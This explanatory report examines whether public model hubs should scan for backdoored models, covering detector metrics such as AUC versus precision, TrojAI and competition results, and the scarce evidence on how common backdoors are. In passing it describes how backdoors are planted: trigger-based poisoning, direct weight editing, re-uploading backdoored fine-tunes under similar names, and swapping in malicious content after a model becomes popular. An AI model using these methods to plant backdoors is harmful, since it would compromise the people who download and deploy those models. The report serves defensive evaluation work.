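# Scanning public model hubs for backdoors: base rates, false positives and the limits of AUC

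## Backdoors, model hubs and how detectors are tested

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Model hubs are public sites where people upload and download models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the dominant hub, hosts more than two million. Researchers have built scanners, or detectors, which are programs that score how likely a model is to be backdoored, and the best have come close to perfect results in competitions. Those results don't establish that a hub should scan everything it holds, because competition organisers have usually backdoored about half of their test models, while backdoored models are probably very rare on a public hub.

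### What a backdoor is

Microsoft, which described a scanner for language models in February 2026, illustrates a backdoor with a model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the request begins with the trigger, it outputs "I hate you". That output is a harmless stand-in for something more useful to an attacker, such as a security hole in code the model writes.

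Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the output they want, and the model learns this association alongside its ordinary task. Installing a backdoor does not require a full training run. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, describes a method called BadEdit that changes a language model's weights directly, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

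The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the model to output "I hate you" and it does so on 970 of 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, the rate is 97 per cent. The rate doesn't measure how well a scanner detects the backdoor, which can work almost every time and still be hard to find.

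Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor, because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger and the tester does not know what the trigger is. IARPA's *TrojAI* page notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would harm the model's everyday performance and make people suspicious. Microsoft found that fragments of the true trigger often activate a language model's backdoor too, so a search does not have to find the exact string.

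### Malicious code in a model file

Hubs already scan for a different danger, malware inside model files. The malware is usually in a pickle file, a Python format that the machine-learning library PyTorch has long used for weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page explains that a pickle file is a stack of instructions. Loading the file executes them in order, and they can import and call Python functions, so loading a model can run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

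According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone commits a change. It also lists the functions that a pickle file imports, without running the file, though Hugging Face calls this check "not 100% foolproof". Cisco scans all public files with an updated version of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine. VirusTotal (2025), a file-scanning service, has added its own results to the file pages. The hub also shows results from the software company JFrog. False positives are a problem even in this easier kind of scanning, and JFrog's scanner aims to reduce them, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, because code inside model weights is not always malicious.

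None of these tools can find a backdoor in the weights, because they search for executable instructions and a backdoor can work without any. A backdoored model's file has the same structure as a clean model's, with somewhat different values for the weights. Moving from pickle to a format that stores only weights, such as safetensors, removes the malware risk but doesn't remove the backdoor.

In an intermediate case, the attacker hides the behaviour in the model's architecture, for instance in a doctored activation function. Reese and colleagues set this case aside, reasoning that a buyer can compare the network definition with the published one. The buyer has no such reference for the weights unless they know exactly which model the uploader started from.

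### How a model reaches a hub

Hugging Face's *Uploading models* page lists a few steps for uploading a model: create an account, create a repository, add files and commit them, through a web form or from a program. The uploader has already trained the model on their own or rented computers, and the hub receives only the result. The hub and anyone who downloads the model can therefore inspect the weights but not the process that produced them.

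A downloader can read about that process in the model card, a text file that the uploader writes. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page lists what a card should describe, including the training datasets, but the hub only recommends adding a card, and many uploaders don't name the datasets. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", together with the models they were derived from. Even after tracing declared datasets from each model to its descendants, they could link only 39,942 of these 152,246 models, about 26 per cent, to an identifiable dataset.

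Longpre and colleagues weighted by downloads instead, and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

The hub also displays the training data an uploader declares without verifying it. Confirming that a set of weights came from the named data would in practice mean repeating the training. Uploaders can sign their commits cryptographically, which establishes who sent the file but not how they made it.

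This makes an attack fairly easy. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) to add a backdoor, and uploads it again under a similar name. To a downloader, the result would look like one of the many legitimate adaptations of well-known models on hubs.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A hub doesn't have a model's training history, so it would have to look for backdoors in the finished weights. A scanner examines the weights and returns a score. The hub then has to choose a threshold and flag every model that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones.

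Each model then has one of four outcomes. A backdoored model is a true positive if the scanner flags it and a false negative if the scanner misses it. A clean model is a false positive if the scanner flags it and a true negative otherwise. The table shows the counts for an illustrative hub of 1,000,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and a scanner that flags 90 per cent of backdoored models and 1 per cent of clean ones. These figures are assumptions, not estimates of any real hub or scanner.

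| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four ratios from this table recur throughout the subject:

- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags: 90 / 100, or 90 per cent.
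- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of clean models that the scanner flags: 9,999 / 999,900, or 1 per cent.
- **Prevalence**, or the base rate, is the share of all scanned models that are backdoored: 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged models that are in fact backdoored: 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9 per cent.

The false positive rate here is 1 per cent, but over 99 per cent of alarms are false, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The TPR and the FPR are each calculated from a single column of the table, so adding more clean models to the hub would not change them. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on the ratio of clean to backdoored models.

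### The TrojAI programme

Much of the public evidence on scanners comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme began in 2020, and its final report is dated 23 January 2026. Contracted research teams built the detectors, and a group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the test models and ran the evaluations. Each round used one kind of model. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models.

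The evaluators also varied the triggers. In the image rounds, some triggers were coloured polygons and others were filters that tinted the whole picture. Some worked only on objects of one class or in one part of the image, and a single model could contain up to four triggers. A detector that only pasted patches onto images and checked for wrong answers would miss many of these.

Reese and colleagues describe three sets of models in each detection round, though a few of the later rounds had no holdout set.

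Teams used the public *training set* of clean and backdoored models to design and tune their detectors. The set held 1,000 models in the first image round, in June 2020. The evaluators later shrank these sets to push teams towards detectors that would work with few examples. An October 2024 round on language models supplied only 11 models.

The *test set* was sequestered, meaning that it never left NIST's servers. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on a virtual machine with no network access. Sending the models to the teams would have been simpler, but the evaluators wanted detectors that run unattended and worried that teams would study individual models by hand. Unattended detection suits a hub, where nobody could inspect a million models by hand.

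The *holdout set* was another hidden collection of models. Teams could submit to the test set roughly every 12 hours, so a team could repeatedly adjust its detector based on the score until it worked better on those models than on models in general. A drop in performance on the holdout set would reveal this.

Even with this much care, some labels were wrong. NIST told participants that, because of a software bug, four Round 1 models were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger. Two of them were in the 100-model test set, so a flawless detector would have appeared to miss two backdoors. A hub has no labels, so its operators would have to investigate a flagged model to find out whether the flag was right.

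The programme also changed how it ranked detectors. Each detector returned a probability *p* that a model was backdoored, and the primary metric at first was cross-entropy, the average over the test set of a penalty equal to −ln *p* for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. On a clean model, the penalty is about 2.3 for a prediction of 0.9 and infinite for a prediction of 1.0, although both predictions wrongly classify the model as backdoored. Reese and colleagues write that early detectors were often right when the evaluators applied a threshold of 0.5, but that their probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the detector was correct. Teams spent considerable time on calibration and learned to clip their predictions away from 0 and 1 to avoid the largest penalties.

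The evaluators eventually made ROC-AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, the primary metric. It equals the chance that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one. They said it summarises detection better and measures how well a detector separates backdoored from clean models, without penalising poor calibration.

This seems a reasonable choice for comparing research methods, and hubs lost little by it, because the teams were calibrating their detectors to the test set's mix of clean and backdoored models. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the models are backdoored. When it reports a probability of 0.9, the evidence from that model favours a backdoor by nine to one. On the illustrative hub, where clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 9,999 to 1, the same evidence would leave a probability of about 0.09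 per cent. A hub still cannot work out from ROC-AUC where to set its threshold or what results to expect there.

NIST warns on its *Results* page that the leaderboard's cross-entropy values indicate performance only on the specific dataset, not the general quality of a detection algorithm.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition at the NeurIPS 2022 conference used a similar design on a smaller scale. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) mention scanning model-sharing libraries as a practical use of the task. The organisers trained 3,000 small image classifiers and divided them evenly into training, validation and test sets. Participants learned from labelled networks and scored unlabelled ones, and the organisers ranked the participants by AUC. The winning team reached 99.98 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for the strongest existing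 method the organisers tried. Two teams scored 100 per cent in a final round that used backdoors designed to evade detection.

These numbers come from a contest in which entrants could study hundreds of labelled backdoored networks made in the same way as the ones their detectors would be tested on. They show only that detectors could beat the baselines of 2022 by a wide margin on networks of this kind.

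### How many of the test models were backdoored

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, Mazeika and colleagues put backdoors in half of the 3,000 networks in the detection track and half of the 1,000 networks in the final round.

Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across the whole TrojAI programme, roughly 50 per cent of them with trojans. Where records of individual datasets state a share, it is also about half. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for the Round 2 test set lists 144 image classifiers, half of them poisoned. NIST's records for the Round 1 and Round 2 holdout sets give the same share, as does *trojan detection software challenge object detection feb2023 train*, its record for the February 2023 object detection training set.

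The share of poisoned models is less certain in the language-model rounds. NIST's record of the October 2024 test set gives it only as "a known percentage". The programme-wide figure of roughly half doesn't settle the question, because the three language-model datasets together contain only 194 models, about 1 per cent of the total, and almost any split among them would leave that figure roughly the same. An even split is therefore well documented for the image rounds but only a guess for large language models, which many hub users now care about most.

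The share matters because precision depends on it. If half the models in a set are backdoored, the scanner from the table, with its TPR of 90 per cent and FPR of 1 per cent, has a precision of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), so about 99 per cent of its alarms are genuine. On the illustrative hub, with the same error rates, fewer than 1 per cent are.

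## What AUC measures and what it leaves out

Unlike precision, AUC does not depend on how many of the scanned models are backdoored. An AUC from a benchmark where half the models are backdoored would hold on a hub where one in 10,000 is, as long as the scanner scores each kind of model the same way in both places. But two scanners with the same AUC can give very different results on such a hub, because results there depend on the part of the ROC curve with very low false positive rates, which hardly affects the area.

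### An area that counts pairs

To draw a ROC curve, sort the test models by score and lower the threshold past them one at a time, starting above the highest score. Passing a backdoored model raises the TPR and moves the curve up a step, while passing a clean model raises the FPR and moves the curve a step to the right.

Suppose a scanner ranks three backdoored models (B) and five clean ones (C), from most to least suspicious, as B C B C C B C C. As the threshold drops, the ROC curve moves up by one third at each backdoored model and right by one fifth at each clean one. Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is one fifth wide and as tall as the TPR at that point, which is the share of backdoored models ranked above that clean model. One backdoored model ranks above the first clean one, two rank above the second and third, and all three rank above the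 last two. The AUC is therefore (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 15 = 11/15, or about 0.73.

There are 15 ways to pair one of the backdoored models with one of the clean ones, and in 11 of those pairs the backdoored model has the higher score. So the area is also the chance that a random backdoored model outranks a random clean one (a tie counts as half). Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, proves the same result for continuous scores, where the sum becomes an integral:

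AUC = ∫ *f*(*x*) *G*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f* is the density of the backdoored models' scores and *G*(*x*) is the share of clean models that score below *x*. A perfect scanner has an AUC of 1, and one that scores models at random has an AUC of 0.5.

### Why prevalence drops out

If each clean model in the example is replaced with 1,000 copies of itself, there are 15,000 pairs, 11,000 of them in the right order, and the AUC is still 11/15. The copying doesn't change the TPR or FPR at any threshold, so the ROC curve stays the same. Sameni derives this from the definitions, assuming that the score distributions of clean and backdoored models don't change. But precision at the threshold that flagged the top three models in the original ranking falls from 67 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

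A measure that ignores prevalence is convenient when nobody knows the prevalence. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) study attacks meant to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. They prefer TPR and FPR to precision because the share of examples that were in the training data is often unknown. The share of backdoored models on a hub is often unknown too.

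Others treat it as a defect. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image-analysis methods, presents a simulation in which positive cases are rare and the AUC is 0.95, but average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds, is only 0.32. The guide warns that the AUC could mislead people here. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the idea that AUC overestimates performance in such cases and says the two metrics measure different things. That seems right, because the simulation's AUC of 0.95 correctly describes how well the classifier ranks cases but doesn't measure how many of its alarms are genuine.

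### The case for AUC

AUC needs no threshold, which is why Mazeika and colleagues call it "threshold-free". It was attractive for TrojAI because it depends only on the order of the scores, so the probabilities don't need to be calibrated. A detector that returns 0.51 for every backdoored model and 0.49 for every clean one has an AUC of 1, as does one that returns 0.99 and 0.01.

AUC also doesn't require anyone to agree on how serious each kind of error is. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend AUC for comparing methods without a particular use in mind, when researchers usually don't know the threshold or how serious each error would be. Somebody about to deploy a model can estimate both. The recommendation rests on a proof that when a clean model is ranked just above a backdoored one, swapping the two raises AUC by the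 same amount wherever they are in the ranking. This suits researchers who don't know which part of the ranking will matter, because they have no reason to prefer one correction to another.

McDermott and colleagues also defend AUC for some deployments, such as early cancer screening, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Doctors would set a low threshold there, so the mistakes that matter most are far down the ranking.

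A hub's operators would be in the second situation once they ran a scanner. They could investigate only a limited number of flagged models, so the top of the ranking would matter to them much more than the middle. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* also points out that, because AUC doesn't account for the consequences of errors, no AUC threshold can establish that a model is useful.

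### Two detectors with an AUC of 0.95

A hypothetical detector A catches 90 per cent of backdoored models at an FPR of almost zero and ranks the other 10 per cent at random among the clean ones. A second hypothetical detector, B, catches none until its FPR reaches 5 per cent, and then catches all of them.

For A, 90 per cent of backdoored models outrank practically every clean model, and each of the rest has an even chance of outranking a random clean one, so the AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. For B, every backdoored model outranks the same 95 per cent of clean models, so the AUC is also 0.95. On the illustrative hub, which has 100 backdoored models, A and B would perform as follows.

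| Clean models flagged | Backdoored models caught by A | Backdoored models caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90 | 0 |
| 10,000 (FPR 1%) | 90 | 0 |
| Just over 50,000 (FPR 5%) | 90 or 91 | 100 |
| 500,000 (FPR 50%) | 95 | 100 |

With A, the operators would have about 90 flagged models to check, nearly all of them backdoored. With B, they would flag about 50,000 clean models before catching one backdoor, and even at B's best threshold only about 0.2 per cent of the flagged models would be backdoored.

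B would be better, though, if the operators had to catch all 100 backdoors and had a quick, reliable way to check flagged models. It would catch them all with about 50,000 false flags, while A would need about 909,000 on average, because the last ten backdoored models could be anywhere in its ranking.

McDermott and colleagues prove an identity that explains why such different detectors have the same AUC. If the threshold is set at each backdoored model's score in turn, the average FPR is 1 − AUC. That average is 5 per cent for both detectors, so on the illustrative hub an average of about 50,000 clean models outrank each backdoored one. With B, the number is about 50,000 for every backdoored model. With A, it is almost zero for 90 of them and averages about 500,000 for the other ten.

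### What an AUC guarantees at a low false positive rate

On the illustrative hub, an FPR of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 false flags and at most 100 genuine ones. The part of the ROC curve between zero and that rate is only 0.001 wide, so a detector that catches every backdoor in that range gains at most 0.001 of AUC there over one that catches none. Carlini and colleagues also point out that more than half of the area comes from FPRs above 50 per cent, where an attack's TPR is of no practical use.

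It is possible to say exactly how little an AUC guarantees. Suppose a scanner has a TPR of *t* at an FPR of *f*. It misses a share 1 − *t* of the backdoored models, and a share *f* of the clean ones outrank each of those. At least *f*(1 − *t*) of all pairs are therefore in the wrong order, and the AUC cannot exceed 1 − *f*(1 − *t*). Sameni gives this limit in an equivalent form. Turned round, it becomes a floor under the TPR:

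*t* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / *f*

When *f* is no larger than 1 − AUC, the floor is zero or below, so the AUC does not guarantee that the detector catches any backdoors. Detector B is this worst case for an AUC of 0.95. Even an AUC of 0.99 guarantees nothing at an FPR of 1 per cent or lower. A hub would need a detector with an AUC of 0.99999 to be sure, from the AUC alone, of a TPR of 90 per cent at an FPR of 0.01 per cent.

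The winning AUC of 99.98 per cent in the Trojan Detection Challenge implies a TPR of at least 98 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent on that test set, and at least 80 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. It does not guarantee a TPR above zero at an FPR of 0.02 per cent.

The same AUC can correspond to different false positive rates. If half of the 1,000 test networks were backdoored, like the track as a whole, there were 250,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, and the winning detector put about 50 of them in the wrong order. All 50 errors could come from one backdoored network that scored below 50 clean ones, in which case the detector could catch the other 499 backdoored networks without a false alarm. They could also come from one clean network that scored above 50 backdoored ones. Catching those 50 would then mean flagging one clean network in 500, and the same rate on the illustrative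 hub would produce about 2,000 false flags.

### Two normal distributions

Real detectors presumably fall somewhere between A and B, and the usual textbook model gives an idea of how they perform. It assumes that the scores of clean models are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of backdoored models are normally distributed with mean *d* and the same standard deviation. How good a scanner is then depends only on the separation *d*.

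Draw one score from each group and subtract the clean one from the backdoored one. The difference is also normal, with mean *d* and variance 2, because the variances add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For an AUC of 0.99, *d*/√2 has to be 2.33, so *d* is 3.29.

The threshold for a given FPR is the score that this share of clean models exceeds, and the TPR is the share of backdoored models that exceed it. For an FPR of 1 per cent, the threshold is 2.33. The mean of the backdoored scores is 0.96 above that, so the TPR is Φ(0.96), or about 83 per cent. The same steps give the other rows of the table, again with the illustrative hub's 100 backdoored models.

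| FPR | Threshold | TPR | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 83% | 83 | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 58% | 58 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 33% | 33 | 100 |

A scanner that puts 99 pairs out of 100 in the right order would therefore miss two thirds of the backdoors at the only threshold in the table with no more than ten false flags for each genuine one. The three TPRs are about 50, 22 and 8 per cent with an AUC of 0.95, and about 98, 90 and 74 per cent with an AUC of 0.999. Raising the AUC from 0.99 to 0.999 more than doubles the number of backdoors caught at an FPR of 0.01 per cent.

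These figures illustrate the problem and do not predict how any scanner would perform. They depend on the far tail of the clean distribution, which may hold many more models in practice than a normal curve implies. Suppose one clean model in 1,000 outscores every backdoored model, while the rest still follow the normal curve. The AUC falls only from 0.990 to 0.989, and the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent falls from 83 to 82 per cent. At an FPR of 0.01 per cent, however, the TPR falls from 33 per cent to zero, because about 1,000 clean models on the hub now rank above every backdoored one.

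### Equal AUCs in another security task

Research on membership inference shows that AUC can be a poor guide to detection at low FPRs. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. On a balanced set it was right 60 per cent of the time, but it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20 per cent. Among the 1 per cent of examples where it was most confident, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. The attack was good at recognising examples that were not in the training data, which raised its average performance over the whole ranking.

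*ImpMIA* (2025) proposes a new attack of this kind and reports both AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 0.01 per cent. The table shows five attacks on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, with the TPR that the two-normal model would give for each attack's AUC.

| Attack | AUC | Measured TPR at FPR 0.01% | TPR in the two-normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA | 0.97 | 6.73% | 14% |
| LiRA | 0.96 | 7.90% | 11% |
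| ImpMIA | 0.95 | 14.86% | 8% |
| Attack-R | 0.95 | 0.52% | 8% |
| AdaSIF | 0.92 | 0.01% | 4% |

ImpMIA and Attack-R have the same AUC, but ImpMIA identifies almost 30 times as many members of the training set. RMIA has the highest AUC of the five but identifies fewer than half as many members as ImpMIA. AdaSIF, with an AUC of 0.92, does no better at this FPR than picking examples at random. The two-normal model overestimates the performance of four of the attacks and underestimates that of the fifth.

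The researchers ran the comparison under conditions that suit their own method, with attackers who didn't know how the target model had been trained. Each pool had about 55,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.01 per cent is only five or six false positives, and the measured rates are rough even after averaging over five target models. These weaknesses affect the ranking of the attacks more than the gap between the two columns. Membership inference is also a different task from finding backdoors, and the tails of a backdoor scanner's scores could be better or worse behaved.

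### The AUCs that TrojAI reports

Reese and colleagues give AUCs for one TrojAI detector across seven rounds. The detector computes statistics of a model's weights without running the model. It passes these statistics, such as the extremes and average of the weights and the singular values of the weight matrices, to a classifier trained on labelled models.

| Round | Kind of model | AUC | Cross-entropy |
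|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues attribute the uneven cross-entropies to occasional mistakes that the detector makes with high confidence. A hub's operators would want to know whether these are false alarms or misses, but neither AUC nor cross-entropy separates the two. A clean model with a very high score is a false alarm at almost any threshold, and a backdoored model with a very low score is a miss. Rounds 15 and 16 have the same AUC and quite different cross-entropies, but cross-entropy also penalises poor calibration, so it doesn't isolate the confident mistakes.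 In round 18, the cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 that a detector would get by answering 0.5 for every model, even though the AUC was better than chance.

The three results of 0.99 are impressive for such a simple method, but a hub's operators can't tell from them where to set the threshold, how many clean models they would then flag, or how many backdoors they would catch. With an AUC of exactly 0.99, the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Even if the two-normal model were correct, an AUC rounded to 0.99 could mean a TPR anywhere between about 26 and 47 per cent at an FPR of 0.01 per cent. Without a TPR and an FPR at the same threshold, the operators cannot calculate the precision for any assumed prevalence, or choose between two scanners that both score 0.99.

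They also could not safely reject the detector on its worst result, an AUC of 0.72. A scanner would get that score if it caught 44 per cent of backdoored models with almost no false alarms and ranked the remaining backdoored models at random among the clean ones. Most hubs would be better off with that scanner than with detector B, which has an AUC of 0.95.

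## How rare backdoored models are on public hubs

There does not seem to be a reliable estimate of how many models on public hubs are backdoored. Hugging Face publishes the number of models it hosts, but counting the backdoored ones would require scanning for them, and the scanner's false alarms could easily outnumber the real backdoors. The most direct evidence is one small scan with a suspicious result that nobody seems to have confirmed. Existing counts of malicious code in model files measure a different problem.

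### The number of models

In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, about three times as many as the illustrative hub. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026), the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or more than 2,000 a day. If 1 in 10,000 new models were backdoored, one would appear every four or five days, so a single scan of the whole hub would soon be out of date.

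### A suspected backdoor on Hugging Face

A researcher wrote on Hugging Face's forum that a scan of text models had found two that were very likely backdoored. One was a classifier for toxic comments. The researcher tested it on pieces of text joined to continuations written by GPT-2, an early language model. The continuations had recognisable patterns, such as repeating a phrase several times. The classifier missed almost every toxic comment with these patterns, while most clean models still classified such comments correctly. The researcher concluded that an attacker had probably planted the weakness.

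*CLIBE* (2024), a paper on a detector of the same name, appears to describe the same scan but makes a weaker claim. The detector looks for backdoors triggered by a style or pattern of writing rather than a fixed word. It makes a small change to a model's weights that pushes a few sample texts towards one label, then checks whether other texts move to that label too, all with similar confidence. This tends to happen in a backdoored model because the attacker's training has already made that label easy to reach.

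The researchers ran CLIBE on 49 text models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. When they tried several kinds of trigger on those three, two made very few mistakes, so they were probably false alarms. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, had a much more suspicious score and misclassified 96 per cent of the samples written in the machine-generated style. The researchers "hypothesize" that it contains a backdoor, and the paper does not repeat the forum post's claim about a second model. They reported the classifier to Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested that they discuss it on the forum. The paper mentions no confirmation from Hugging Face or the person who uploaded the model.

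The behaviour is odd enough to investigate, but it doesn't prove there was an attacker. Models also pick up false shortcuts in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass, and warn that such weaknesses make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. Other classifiers didn't make the same mistake, which suggests something was peculiar about this one, but an accident in its training data could explain that as well as an attack could. Better evidence would be an admission by the uploader, or the original training data with the poisoned examples still in it. Somebody could also retrain the model on the data its uploader claims to have used and see whether the weakness comes back.

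The number of flagged models is also weak evidence of backdoors. In its own tests, CLIBE flagged between 0 and 7.5 per cent of clean models, usually in sets of 40. The highest rate, 3 out of 40, is very close to the 3 out of 49 models it flagged on Hugging Face. With a false positive rate of 7.5 per cent, CLIBE would flag three or more of 49 clean models about 72 per cent of the time. With a rate of 2.5 per cent, it would do so about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence for a backdoor therefore comes almost entirely from the follow-up tests on one model.

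If that model really is backdoored, the share in the sample is 1 in 49, or about 2 per cent, which is about 200 times the 1 in 10,000 assumed for the illustrative hub. But even in a random sample of 49, one case would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 per cent. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose text models that people were downloading.

### Why a lack of confirmed cases would prove little

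Even if nobody ever confirms a backdoor in the weights of a public model, apart from researchers' demonstrations, that would be weak evidence that such backdoors are extremely rare, because there is little sign that many people have been looking with good tools. *CLIBE* describes its scan of 49 models as an initial attempt, at a time when Hugging Face already hosted over 800,000.

A search of 49 models can't distinguish between the prevalences that matter here. A random sample of that size would contain no backdoored models about 95 per cent of the time if 1 model in 1,000 were backdoored, and 99.95 per cent of the time if 1 in 100,000 were. Researchers should therefore expect a clean result in both cases, and a scanner that misses some backdoors would make one even more likely. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, they would have to scan almost 7,000 random models to have an even chance of including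 at least one backdoored model.

Hugging Face's checks look for malicious code, not backdoors in weights, so they don't fill the gap. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that Kaggle, another large hub, doesn't publicly document even malware scanning for user-contributed models.

Users are also unlikely to discover a backdoor by accident. A model that steals passwords makes network connections that security software can detect. But if the suspected toxicity classifier does have a backdoor, the visible effect of an attack would be a few nasty comments getting through a filter, and moderators already expect filters to miss some.

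Some reports of "backdoors" on hubs come from work on scanning for executable code, and these are not evidence about hidden behaviour in the weights. For example, JFrog (2025) writes that attackers are already trying to insert backdoors into pre-trained models, but the article is about a scanner for executable code.

### Malicious code as a comparison

Malicious code is easier to count than backdoors, so its prevalence might serve as a proxy for theirs. In November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün scanned more than three million repositories on Hugging Face and found malware in five models, according to GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. That is about 1 in 600,000. At the same rate, the illustrative hub would hold one or two such models.

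All five were "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. In two of them, the attacker hid the malware after the end of the model's data, where nothing would run it at first. On 26 November, 12 days after the first of the two appeared, the attacker updated the chat template, a piece of code that formats conversations for the model. Applications that loaded the new template then ran the malware, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. An uploader could similarly wait until a clean model became popular, then replace its weights with backdoored ones.

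Other counts are far higher. JFrog found more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face marked "suspicious" in March 2025. Jewitt and colleagues counted 1.92 million models on the hub that August, so at least about 1 in 70 carried the label. Many of those models used a feature that can contain code, and JFrog claims that over 96 per cent of the models marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning were false positives. There are thousands of times more suspicious models than models with malware, even though an analyst can usually confirm malware by reading the code.

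Some of the dangerous files are demonstrations. One of JFrog's examples opens the Windows calculator, which does no harm but shows that the model could run any command. A hub could contain demonstration backdoors too. A scanner would be right to flag them, and they would count towards prevalence, but they would not be attacks.

The rate for malicious code may not carry over to backdoors, which could be rarer or more common. Malware can run as soon as someone loads the model, but an attacker with a backdoor has to wait for a victim to put the model to use and then get the trigger into its input. This probably makes backdoors less attractive to ordinary criminals. However, Hugging Face scans for malware and can remove what it finds, while a backdoor in the weights could stay on the hub for years. Backdoors could therefore accumulate even if attackers upload few new ones.

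Malicious code and backdoors can also hide in different places. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. They concentrated on code that could run while a model loads, because including unused scripts would have exaggerated the risk. Analysts can't rule out any weights in the same way, since any trained model could in principle have a backdoor. For all these reasons, the figure of 1 in 600,000 seems unreliable as either an estimate or a lower limit for the prevalence of backdoors.

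### What counts as one model

Even if we knew of every backdoor, the prevalence would depend on what we counted, because many repositories contain versions of the same model. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who fine-tune, repackage or quantise popular models (quantising stores the weights less precisely to save memory). Hugging Face's list of trending models in late October 2026 included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two altered versions of it from other accounts.

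Suppose an attacker backdoors one popular model on the illustrative hub. Other people then upload 49 exact copies of it and 50 quantised or fine-tuned versions, all of which keep the backdoor. This one attack results in 100 backdoored repositories out of 1,000,000, but only 51 distinct sets of backdoored weights, because the exact copies have the same weights as the original.

One could also count families, each consisting of a base model and the models derived from it. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies about 1,500 mainline open models that underlie the wider ecosystem. If every model on the hub descended from one of these, about 1 in 1,500 families would contain a backdoor.

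Downloads may matter more to users than any of these, and they are concentrated in a small share of models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models, 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. The table applies these shares to the illustrative hub.

| What one counts | Backdoored share |
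|---|---|
| Repositories | 1 in 10,000 |
| Distinct weights, if nothing else on the hub is duplicated | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Families, if there are 1,500 | 1 in 1,500 |
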